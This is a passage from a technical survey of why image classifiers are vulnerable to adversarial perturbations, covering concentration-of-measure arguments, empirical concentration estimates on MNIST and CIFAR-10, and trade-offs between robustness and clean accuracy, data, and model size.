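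Overlap probably explains a few percentage points of the shortfall at the usual budget, and no sound calculation has shown that it explains more.

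## Arguments from high-dimensional geometry

Several theorists have argued that adversarial examples are inevitable even when no two classes overlap. They start from the ordinary mistakes that a classifier makes on unaltered inputs. They add a fact about spaces with many dimensions, where a set of points can be rare and still be close to nearly everything. In outline, the argument is:

1. Images spread out in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value.
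2. When data spread out like this, almost every point is near any set that holds a non-negligible share of the probability. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, where "measure" means probability.
3. Every real classifier gets a non-negligible share of inputs wrong.
4. Most inputs are therefore close to an error, and an attacker can move them onto it.

The reasoning is valid, and every existing classifier of photographs makes some errors. It is much less clear whether photographs are spread out in the way that concentration of measure requires.

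### Rare sets that are close to everything

If you toss 3,072 coins, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, about 1% of outcomes have 1,601 heads or more. A typical outcome has about 1,536 heads, so turning 65 tails to heads, or 2% of the coins, is enough to make it one of these rare outcomes. Such a small change is enough because the number of heads is a sum of many independent parts. It can range from 0 to 3,072, but it nearly always falls within about 80 of the middle.

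Isoperimetric inequalities limit how hard a rare set can be to reach. According to the classical inequality, the sphere has the smallest area of all closed surfaces around a given volume. The versions for probability distributions concern a set of given probability that is enlarged to include every point within some distance of it. They give a lower bound on the probability of the enlarged set.

For Gaussian data the limit is exact. Suppose each of the 3,072 coordinates is an independent normal variable with variance 1. A typical point then has a length of about 55, and two random points are about 78 apart. If a classifier's errors have probability $\mu$, the share of points within an $\ell_2$ distance ε of an error is at least

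$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. With 1% error, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, which gives:

| $\ell_2$ perturbation | Smallest possible share of points within reach of an error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 2.33 | 50% |
| 4.65 | 99% |

So a perturbation of 2.33, about 4% of the length of a typical point, reaches an error from at least half of all points.

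The best case for the defender is that the errors form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. For example, the classifier might be wrong exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. Half of all points have a positive first coordinate, so an attacker can turn any of them into an error with a change of at most 2.33. Other arrangements are worse for the defender. If the errors are the 1% of points farthest from the origin, a change of the same size can reach an error from about 83% of points, because nearly all points are almost the same distance from the origin.

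The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions. A perturbation of size 2.33 has the same effect on a single normal variable, where it is more than twice the size of a typical value. Adding dimensions only increases the typical distance of points from the origin, so the same perturbation is smaller relative to that distance.

If the colour values of an image were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, all distances would be a quarter of those in the table. The usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for images would then correspond to 2 in the table, and any classifier with 1% clean error would have a robust accuracy of at most 63%.

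In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the same data give almost no limit. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) extended the Gaussian inequality to other norms in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. For independent coordinates of equal variance, the formula stays the same, with ε now the $\ell_\infty$ budget. A half-space that depends on a single coordinate attains the bound; the attacker may change all 3,072 values, but only one affects its output. A budget of 8/255 is only about 0.13 standard deviations, so the share of points guaranteed to be vulnerable rises from 1% to 1.4%.

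### Two concentric spheres

The best-known test of the argument uses an artificial task. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) placed data on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier had to tell which sphere a point was on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million more. They then ran PGD, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its true label could not change. The attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

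Gilmer and colleagues' theorem covers every classifier for this task. If a classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere is $p$, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions. In 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and only about 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures and various amounts of data, and found that the networks' errors were about as far from typical points as the theorem allows. On this task, then, the error rate alone was enough to account for the adversarial examples.

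The theorem gives no limit for a classifier that makes no errors, and one of the architectures achieved this. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 axes, and it classifies every point correctly if each semi-axis has a length between 1 and 1.3. When it was trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points, all 500 fell in that range. With one million training points, 325 were outside it, yet the estimated error rate was only about $10^{-20}$. This is because a random point is a mixture of all 500 directions, so the axes that are too long offset those that are too short. An attacker can instead move along a single bad axis, where the other axes don't offset its error.

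Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and continued with ordinary training. After 1,000 steps, the network had adversarial examples again. The average loss fell during this training, while the worst-case loss rose.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) obtains a robust classifier for the spheres in a different way, by linking points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above $\sqrt{2}$. Nearly all pairs of random points on the inner sphere are about $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so these points form one large cluster, while points on the outer sphere stay isolated. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails because points on the outer sphere are usually closer to the inner sphere's points than to each other. The spheres therefore show how a tiny error rate can cause widespread vulnerability, but they are not evidence that a robust classifier cannot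 exist.

### From spheres to wider classes of data

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) removed the need to assume that the data has a particular shape. It uses a concentration function $\alpha(b)$, which is the largest share of points that can be further than $b$ from any set holding at least half of the probability. If a classifier's error rate is above $\alpha(b_1)$, an attacker with budget $b_1$ can reach an error from more than half of all points. With a total budget of $b_1 + b_2$, the attacker can reach one from all but a share $\alpha(b_2)$ of points.

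Suppose that at least half of all points are more than $b_1$ from any error. By concentration, all but a share $\alpha(b_1)$ of the space is within $b_1$ of these points. The error set is larger than $\alpha(b_1)$, so some error must be within $b_1$ of one of them, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of all points are therefore within $b_1$ of an error, and by the definition of $\alpha(b_2)$, all but a share $\alpha(b_2)$ of the space is within $b_1 + b_2$ of an error.

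Many standard distributions concentrate strongly enough for this to matter, including random permutations and uniform distributions on balls and cubes. The theorem also covers attackers who can completely replace a few values, provided that the values are independent. With 3,072 independent values and a 1% error rate, an attacker who can replace 169 values, about 5.5%, can reach an error from at least 99% of inputs. However, neighbouring values in a photograph are far from independent.

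Requiring the whole dataset to concentrate is awkward when the classes form separate clusters. If cats and dogs were far apart and all the errors were among the cats, no small perturbation would move a dog onto an error. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, therefore applies the argument to one class at a time. The assumption is a transport inequality due to Talagrand. For every other distribution $\nu$, the distance $W_2$ over which one must move the class distribution $P$ to turn it into $\nu$ satisfies

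$$W_2(\nu, P) \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2 \, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, P)},$$

where KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and σ acts as a noise level. Gaussians satisfy this, and so do uniform distributions on spheres and the output of a smooth image generator that takes Gaussian noise as its input.

If the classifier's error rate on the class is $e$, its accuracy under attack starts to collapse once the perturbation exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/e)}$, and at twice that size it is no higher than $e$. For a 1% error rate, the two distances are 3.03σ and 6.07σ. This bound is weaker than the exact Gaussian result, which reaches 1% accuracy at 4.65σ, because it rests on a broader assumption. The attacker here moves along the surface on which the data lie.

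Dohmatob also states an incorrect corollary for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with a critical budget that is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If it were correct, the theorem would be relevant at standard image budgets. For the Gaussian classifier that is wrong only when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, the corollary implies an accuracy of at most 1% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.11, but the actual accuracy is about 98.7%. The proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction when converting between norms.

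Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, assume nothing about the error rate. They consider images as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, and a class $c$ whose probability density never exceeds $U_c$, where a uniform distribution over the whole cube has density 1. If the classifier gives the label $c$ to at most half of the cube, then at least a share

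$$1 - U_c \, \frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

of the class is either misclassified or within an $\ell_2$ distance ε of a point with another label. For a class that fills half of the cube evenly, $U_c$ is 2, and a perturbation of 1 is enough for 99.94% of its points. The diagonal of the cube, with 3,072 dimensions, is about 55.

### Errors that count, and classifiers without any

The theorems differ in what they assume and in what they count as a successful attack:

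| Setting | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the classifier | A nearby point counts if the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spheres | Uniform on each sphere | Some errors on the inner sphere | Puts it on the wrong sphere |
| Any concentrated space | The whole distribution concentrates | Some errors | Gets that point's own label wrong |
| One class at a time | The class satisfies Talagrand's inequality | Some errors on the class | Gives it a label other than the original one |
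| Cube | The class has limited density | Gives the class at most half of the cube | Gives it a label other than the original one |

The two definitions in the last column are equivalent if small changes never alter the true label, but on the cube small changes can alter it. Suppose class A fills the half where the first coordinate is below 0.5, and class B fills the other half. A classifier that cuts the cube at 0.5 makes no errors. Every point in class A is still within 0.5 of the cut, so it counts as vulnerable under the theorem, even though moving it across the cut changes its true label to B.

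The other theorems count a point as vulnerable if any misclassified input is near it, so, unlike the optimal transport limit, they do not apply to a classifier without errors. They show only how much robustness is possible at a given error rate.

Robustness can require an extremely low ordinary error rate, though. On the Gaussian data, keeping the robust error to 1% requires an ordinary error rate below about 1 in 130,000 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, and below about 1 in 8 billion at a budget of 4. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that if real data behaved like their spheres, a model could still resist small perturbations, but only by making far fewer ordinary mistakes. That would be a problem for adversarial training, which usually lowers ordinary accuracy.

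### Why the question is ill-posed

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their paper's title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is "ill-posed". Every classification problem has a limit on robustness that no classifier can exceed, but the limit depends on the data distribution, the norm and the size of the perturbations allowed. The question can't be answered without specifying all three, and nobody can specify the distribution of photographs.

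The bound that Shafahi and colleagues proved depends heavily on the data. If each colour value in a class of images stays within half of the 0-to-1 range, then even if the images are otherwise random, the class's maximum density, $U_c$, is $2^{3072}$. The bound then guarantees nothing until the perturbation exceeds about 18, which is 37 times the usual $\ell_2$ budget. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the same formula gives a negative lower bound on the share of vulnerable images at 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly attain their bound for this norm, so a better proof wouldn't strengthen it much.

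Shafahi and colleagues also show that adding dimensions does not by itself make classifiers easier to fool. If every pixel of an MNIST digit is replaced with a 2-by-2 block of identical pixels, the image has 3,136 values instead of 784. The size of the perturbation that fools every classifier doubles, but so does the Euclidean length of the image, so the relative size of the perturbation is unchanged. CIFAR-10 images have about as many dimensions as these enlarged digits, yet networks trained on them were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a lower limit on robustness for more complex images. However, their experiment compares trained networks, so it can't distinguish a lower limit from worse training.

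Computational difficulty is unlikely to protect classifiers in general from attackers searching for nearby errors. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that when the input values are independent, an attacker can find such errors in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the number of values.

### Whether real images concentrate

A single set of images that has the required probability and few other images near it is enough to show that a dataset does not concentrate. A classifier that misclassified exactly those images would be fairly robust, even if no one could train it.

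Gilmer and colleagues found such a set for MNIST by making a flat cut across the direction in which the digits vary most. The set contains 1% of the images, and its mean $\ell_2$ distance from the rest is 6.59. An ordinary network with 0.7% error had a mean distance to its nearest error of 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an estimated error of 1.4% and an estimated mean distance of 5.0. Adversarial training had moved the errors much farther away without making them rarer, which would have been nearly impossible on the spheres.

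Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a method that works for any dataset. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it goes like this:

1. Rank the training images by how close their neighbours are, and keep a certain share of those in the densest regions.
2. Sort these images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error set.
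4. Adjust the share in the first step until the error set has the required probability and as few images as possible within the attacker's reach.
5. Measure the result on test images.

For $\ell_2$ attacks, they build the error set from balls instead. They prove that the best such set approaches the true optimum as the amount of data and the number of boxes or balls grow, although their search may not find that set. Any set the search finds is valid evidence against concentration, so the method can only overstate how much vulnerability concentration makes unavoidable.

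They compared these sets with the published results of robust networks that had similar clean error rates:

| Dataset and budget | Error set found, before and after attack | Trained network, before and after attack | Gap after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% | 2.4 points |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | 1.00% → 20.00% | 17.9 points |
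| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% | 23.8 points |

On CIFAR-10, concentration could account for at most 29 of the network's 53 percentage points of error under attack, and 14 of those 29 were errors the network made even without an attack. The gap on MNIST in the $\ell_\infty$ norm was small, but a better search could have widened it, so it does not show that the network was close to a limit.

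On CIFAR-10, a better search showed that concentration limits robustness less than earlier estimates suggested. Prescott and colleagues searched only half-spaces, because these are optimal for some Gaussian data and the distance from an image to a half-space has a simple formula. They also have few parameters, so a result on training images carries over to new images with much less data. The earlier method had put the possible robust accuracy of a classifier with about 5% clean error at about 82% for perturbations of 8/255. Half-spaces raised this figure to more than 93%, which means that concentration forces fewer than 2 percentage points of additional error.

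Together with a 5% clean error rate, concentration would explain less than 7 percentage points of the 26% error that the best CIFAR-10 networks have under attack. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on the image datasets they tested.

The contrast with independent colour values is just as large in the $\ell_2$ norm. Mahloujifar and colleagues found an error set for CIFAR-10 that grew only from 5.14% to 5.83% at a budget of 0.49. If the colour values were independent with a standard deviation of 0.25, any error set of that size would grow to at least 63% at the same budget.

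Average brightness helps to explain the difference. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 can raise the average brightness of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.009. If all the colour values were independent, average brightness would hardly vary between images, and 0.009 would be two standard deviations. Average brightness varies much more between real photographs. If its standard deviation is 0.1, for example, 0.009 is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and an error set made up of the brightest 5% of photographs would grow only to about 6%.

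### The errors a classifier would really make

No sensible training method would produce a classifier that is wrong about the brightest photographs and right about all the others. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) make this objection to measurements of concentration in general. The search for an error set ignores the labels, so randomly reassigning every label would not change the set it finds.

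Two Gaussian clusters, one for each class, illustrate the problem. Errors are hardest to reach when they are at the far end of one cluster, where all nearby points have the same label and the simplest classifier would be right. Real classifiers tend to make their errors between the clusters. Suppose the clusters' centres are 6 standard deviations apart and the classifier is wrong about 1% of the data. An attacker who can move a point by up to 2 standard deviations can reach an error from 24% of points if the errors are at the far end of one cluster, and from 37% if they are in a band around the midpoint between the clusters.

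To find more realistic error sets, Zhang and Evans use a dataset in which many people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

$$1 - (\text{share for the official label}) + (\text{largest share for any other label}).$$

If 70% of people see a cat, 30% see a dog and the official label is "cat", the uncertainty is 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6. It is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one. Images that leading classifiers get wrong have a much higher average uncertainty than random images. Zhang and Evans therefore repeat the search only among error sets whose average uncertainty is about as high as that of real classifiers' errors.

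This considerably lowers the estimated limit on robust accuracy, both at 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and at 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm. They suggest that images with uncertain labels may explain more of the vulnerability of current networks than concentration does. But the new limit is less general, because they chose the required uncertainty to match existing classifiers. It applies only to classifiers that keep making mistakes on similarly ambiguous images, and a classifier that got more of those images right could exceed it.

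Zhang and Evans propose letting classifiers abstain when the label is uncertain. Shafahi and colleagues had also considered a "don't know" answer. They noted that an attacker could then perturb a clear image until the classifier abstains, which would also make the classifier less useful.

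## What robustness costs in accuracy, data, model size and computation

A much more robust classifier of photographs probably exists, because neither overlap between classes nor concentration of measure explains most of the errors that image classifiers make under attack. But it might have to be less accurate on unaltered images, or need more training examples, parameters or computation than anyone can supply. Theorists have proved that each of these trade-offs exists for some artificial task, and researchers disagree about how closely photographs resemble those tasks.

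### Accuracy on unaltered images

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task with one reliable feature and many weak ones. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the other 5%. Every other feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

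Suppose an attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2η, or 0.06. This is far too small to hide whether the first feature is +1 or −1, but enough to move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class, so a classifier that averages them is right only 0.13% of the time.

Every other classifier faces a version of the same problem. Consider inputs whose first feature indicates one class while their weak features come from the distribution of the other. In unaltered data, this happens when the first feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time. Under attack, it happens when the first feature is right, which is 95% of the time. A classifier that trusts the first feature in these cases is therefore wrong on unaltered data and right under attack, and the cases are 19 times as common under attack. If $p$ is the reliability of the first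 feature, this gives

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error}.$$

When $p$ is 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More data would not raise these limits, because they apply even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

Results on real datasets fit this account. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST. With larger training sets, it gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training, perhaps because ordinary training needs many examples to find weak features.

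Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker can push across the decision boundary. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that had a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a robust accuracy of 48.6%. Its robust error was therefore 51.4%, made up of 15.5 points of natural error and 35.9 points of boundary error.

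TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this split, minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how much the model's output changes under the worst perturbation the search finds, and it does not use the label. A weight on the second loss sets the balance between the two. On a subset of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues found that raising this weight from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy from 79.9% to 82.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 88.9%. On CIFAR-10, the same change increased robust accuracy by 5 points and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point.

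Zhang and colleagues also give an example of an extreme trade-off. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on unaltered data, but an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without an attack. However, moving an input into the next stripe changes its true label, and the usual limits on changes to images are meant to prevent this.

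Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proves a much more general result. Let $R(f)$ be the average cross-entropy of a classifier $f$ on unaltered inputs and $R_\varepsilon(f)$ its average under attack. Then

$$R(f) + R_\varepsilon(f) \ge \tfrac{1}{6}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_1^2\Big].$$

If an attacker can always change the output from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the two losses must add up to at least 0.33. The actual sum would be at least 1.7. The bound is loose because it is general. The result means that robustness reduces accuracy if small changes to the input greatly change the output of every nearly optimal classifier. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for photographs.

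Yang and colleagues reply that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inherent in image classification. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the classes overlap, and the attacker's budget is at least as large as the distance between the class means of each weak feature. In standard datasets, images of different classes are several times the attacker's budget apart. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for any distribution whose classes are that well separated.

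This measurement cannot show whether there is a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because almost any sample with so many features looks well separated in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A sample from the artificial task would also look well separated, even though that task has the trade-off.

There is a better reason to doubt that this trade-off explains the poor results on photographs. Even in the artificial task, a classifier that uses only the first feature has a robust accuracy of 95%. The trade-off could hold robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 near its present level only if the features that survive an attack were not enough to classify about a quarter of the images. This is unlikely, because people can still recognise most of the altered images. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that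 people ignore. That could explain why robust models lose several points of clean accuracy, but not why attacks still succeed so often.

Yang and colleagues found that much of the shortfall comes from networks being less robust on test images than on training images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on training images but 43.5% on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced the gap for a network trained with TRADES from 43 points to 26 and raised its robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. Such a gap suggests that the network has too few training examples or makes poor use of them.

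### The number of examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Their main task is to separate two Gaussian classes with opposite means. The learner can multiply each training example by its label, average the results and use the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

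Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of 1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 6, and the attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5. The averaging method then typically gives the following results:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | Below 0.1% |
| 4 | Above 99.99% | 8% |
| 9 | Above 99.99% | 78% |
| 16 | Above 99.99% | 99% |

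When a classifier is trained on one example, each of its weights is mostly noise. On unaltered inputs, the effects of the noisy weights largely cancel out. But an attacker can choose the sign of each change to the input, so that these effects all add up. To resist the attack, the learner needs enough examples to average out the noise.

If the noise is about as large as it can be for one example to give 99% clean accuracy, the number needed for robustness with $d$ features is proportional to

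$$\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}.$$

No other method can succeed with many fewer examples. If the number of examples is smaller than this by a factor of about $\log d$, the expected robust accuracy of any learning algorithm is essentially no better than guessing.

How many more examples robustness requires depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds every feature to the nearer of the two values needs only one example, because rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1. Most pixels in MNIST digits, unlike those in colour photographs, are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed.

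The extra examples do not need labels. In the same Gaussian task, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) train an ordinary classifier on a few labelled examples, use it to label many others, then train a second classifier on those. This works because the first classifier is already accurate, even though an attacker could easily fool it. The method needs more unlabelled examples than it would labelled ones, but only by a constant factor.

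Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and reached 62.5% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the previous best, a TRADES network. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave a robust accuracy of zero. In the Gaussian task, however, if only half of the unlabelled examples belong to either class, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in total. The method therefore avoids labelling the extra images, but still requires finding relevant ones.

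In theory, the shortage of data can be far worse. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs tasks that make robust learning hopeless for any given number of training examples. In the task for 50,000 examples, each input has 23 features. The first 22 are each randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of their 4,194,304 possible patterns. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number.

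An ordinary classifier can predict every label correctly from the last feature alone. An attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to use the rule instead. The training examples cover at most 1.2% of the patterns and give no information about the others. Averaged over all possible rules, no learning method can exceed a robust accuracy of about 50.6%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for every rule.

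This is consistent with *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), even though Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn argue there that a shortage of data is probably not the obstacle. They prove that if a robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed to identify it is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, which can be large. The Gaussian task has about $2^d$ candidates, so the number of examples is proportional to $d$. The 23-feature task has $2^{4{,}194{,}304}$ possible rules, so the logarithm is in the millions.

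The number of photographs needed to train a robust classifier depends on how much the learner can assume about them in advance. Bubeck and colleagues suggest assuming that a neural network could generate images of each class. It is then enough to have a number of examples roughly proportional to the generator's number of weights times its number of layers. For a generator with 10 million weights, that is already far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so the result does not show that CIFAR-10 is large enough.

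Prach and Lampert looked for signs of their artificial task in CIFAR-10. They ranked the images' principal components, the directions in which the images vary, from most variance to least. Removing the first 512 components leaves only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on the remainder still reached about 85% test accuracy. A network trained on only the first 16 components, which contain 72% of the variance, fitted over 99% of its training images but classified only 43% of test images correctly.

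They then kept the first 16 components and all those after the 512th. An ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy on these images, while a network built to be provably robust had a certified accuracy of only 35%. So CIFAR-10, much like the artificial tasks, has many useful features that are small enough for an attacker to erase. Certified accuracy might be low because the large features lack the necessary information, or because 50,000 images are too few to learn how to use them. The second explanation looks more likely, because certified accuracy rose by about 5 points each time the training set doubled. However, these networks were not adversarially trained, and the $\ell_2$ budget was small, at 36/255.

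The Gaussian theorem is less convincing when applied to photographs because it assumes that the evidence is spread evenly over thousands of independent features and that the learner has no prior knowledge of their pattern. Its square-root factor shows that a large gap in the data needed is possible, but it can't be used to predict how many photographs would be enough.

### Adversarial training with too few examples

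With very little data, adversarial training can produce lower robust accuracy than ordinary training. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for linear classifiers that separate the training examples by the widest possible margin. In the paper's task, the first feature is 6 for one class and −6 for the other, and the remaining features are noise. The attacker can change only the first feature, by less than 6, so the best classifier uses only that feature.

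When there are fewer examples than features, the noise also separates the training examples by chance. Adversarial training moves every example towards the true boundary, which makes the first feature seem less useful than it is, so the classifier relies more on noise. With 50 examples, 1,000 features, noise of standard deviation 1 and a budget of 4.5, the formula in the paper gives a typical robust error of about 2% for ordinary training and 31% for adversarial training. The clean error also rises, from almost zero to about 2%.

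Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training also backfired on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker could cover a 2-by-2 square of pixels, but helped again with more images. The proof depends on an attack aimed directly at the feature that identifies the class, as when a mask covers part of an object or motion blur hides its outline. The usual $\ell_\infty$ attacks on photographs spread small changes over the whole image, so this result does not imply that adversarial training backfires at 8/255.

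### The number of parameters

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. A small constant guarantees that small perturbations have small effects. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a model needs a great many parameters to fit noisy data with a small Lipschitz constant.

Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each, and that the labels are partly random, with a noise variance of $\sigma^2$. If a model with $p$ parameters has an average squared training error below $\sigma^2$ by a margin $g$, it must have memorised some of the noise. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of the order of

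$$\frac{g}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. To keep this constant from growing with the size of the problem, the model needs about $nd$ parameters, whereas merely fitting the data takes about $n$.

The proof starts with a single function and random labels of 1 and −1:

1. Assume isoperimetry, a strong form of concentration of measure. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ then stays close to its average on nearly all inputs, so it cannot output both 1 and −1 often. At least one of these outputs has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
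2. The function therefore fits all $n$ random labels with a probability of at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ functions that differ noticeably, again ignoring logarithmic factors.
4. The chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. By this formula, a model with 10 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant about four times as large as a model with 154 million. In general, smoothness cannot require many more than $nd$ parameters, because a model with $n(d+1)$ parameters can store every training image and its label and surround each image with a smooth bump. Such a model might still be useless on new images.

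The figure of 154 million comes from counting all 3,072 colour values as independent directions. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law also holds with an effective dimension, which reflects how many ways the images actually vary. Using it makes a large difference on MNIST, where $nd$ is 47 million but Mądry and colleagues' robust accuracy jumped to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters. Assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that an MNIST model needs 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion, more than any robust ImageNet model had at the time. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

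Prach and Lampert's figures allow a similar estimate for CIFAR-10. If the first 16 principal components contain 72% of the variance, the largest contains at least 4.5%. In data that varied equally in every direction, a component could be that large only if there were about 22 directions or fewer. An effective dimension of 22 would reduce the requirement from 154 million parameters to 1.1 million. The law also applies to mixtures of distributions, so the requirement would be higher if the images fell into many clusters that were each more evenly spread.

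Isoperimetry in the full pixel space is thus the assumption that fits photographs worst, and the factor of $d$ depends on it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) removes the assumption. For arbitrary data within a bounded region, its bound on the Lipschitz constant is proportional to $\sqrt{n/p}$, with no factor of $d$. A second bound, $n^{1/d}$ times the noise margin, holds for any number of parameters, but $n^{1/d}$ is only about 1.004 for CIFAR-10.

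Part of the law holds under a weaker form of concentration. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves the original rate for data with heavier tails, if the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61 times the number of examples. For larger models, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls to the order of $n\sqrt{d}/p$. Ignoring constants, that would reduce the number of parameters required for CIFAR-10 from about 154 million to 2.8 million.

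The law describes how the parameter requirement grows, but its constants keep it from giving a usable parameter count for a particular dataset. Even under isoperimetry, Peter's explicit bound is at most 1/512 of $\sqrt{nd/p}$, so on CIFAR-10 it cannot exceed 1 for a model with more than about 600 parameters.

The law also applies only to models that fit noise. If the labels follow a smooth rule exactly, a small model might represent that rule. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the difficult images in a dataset as its noise, but they note that stopping training before the model fits these images could avoid the requirement.

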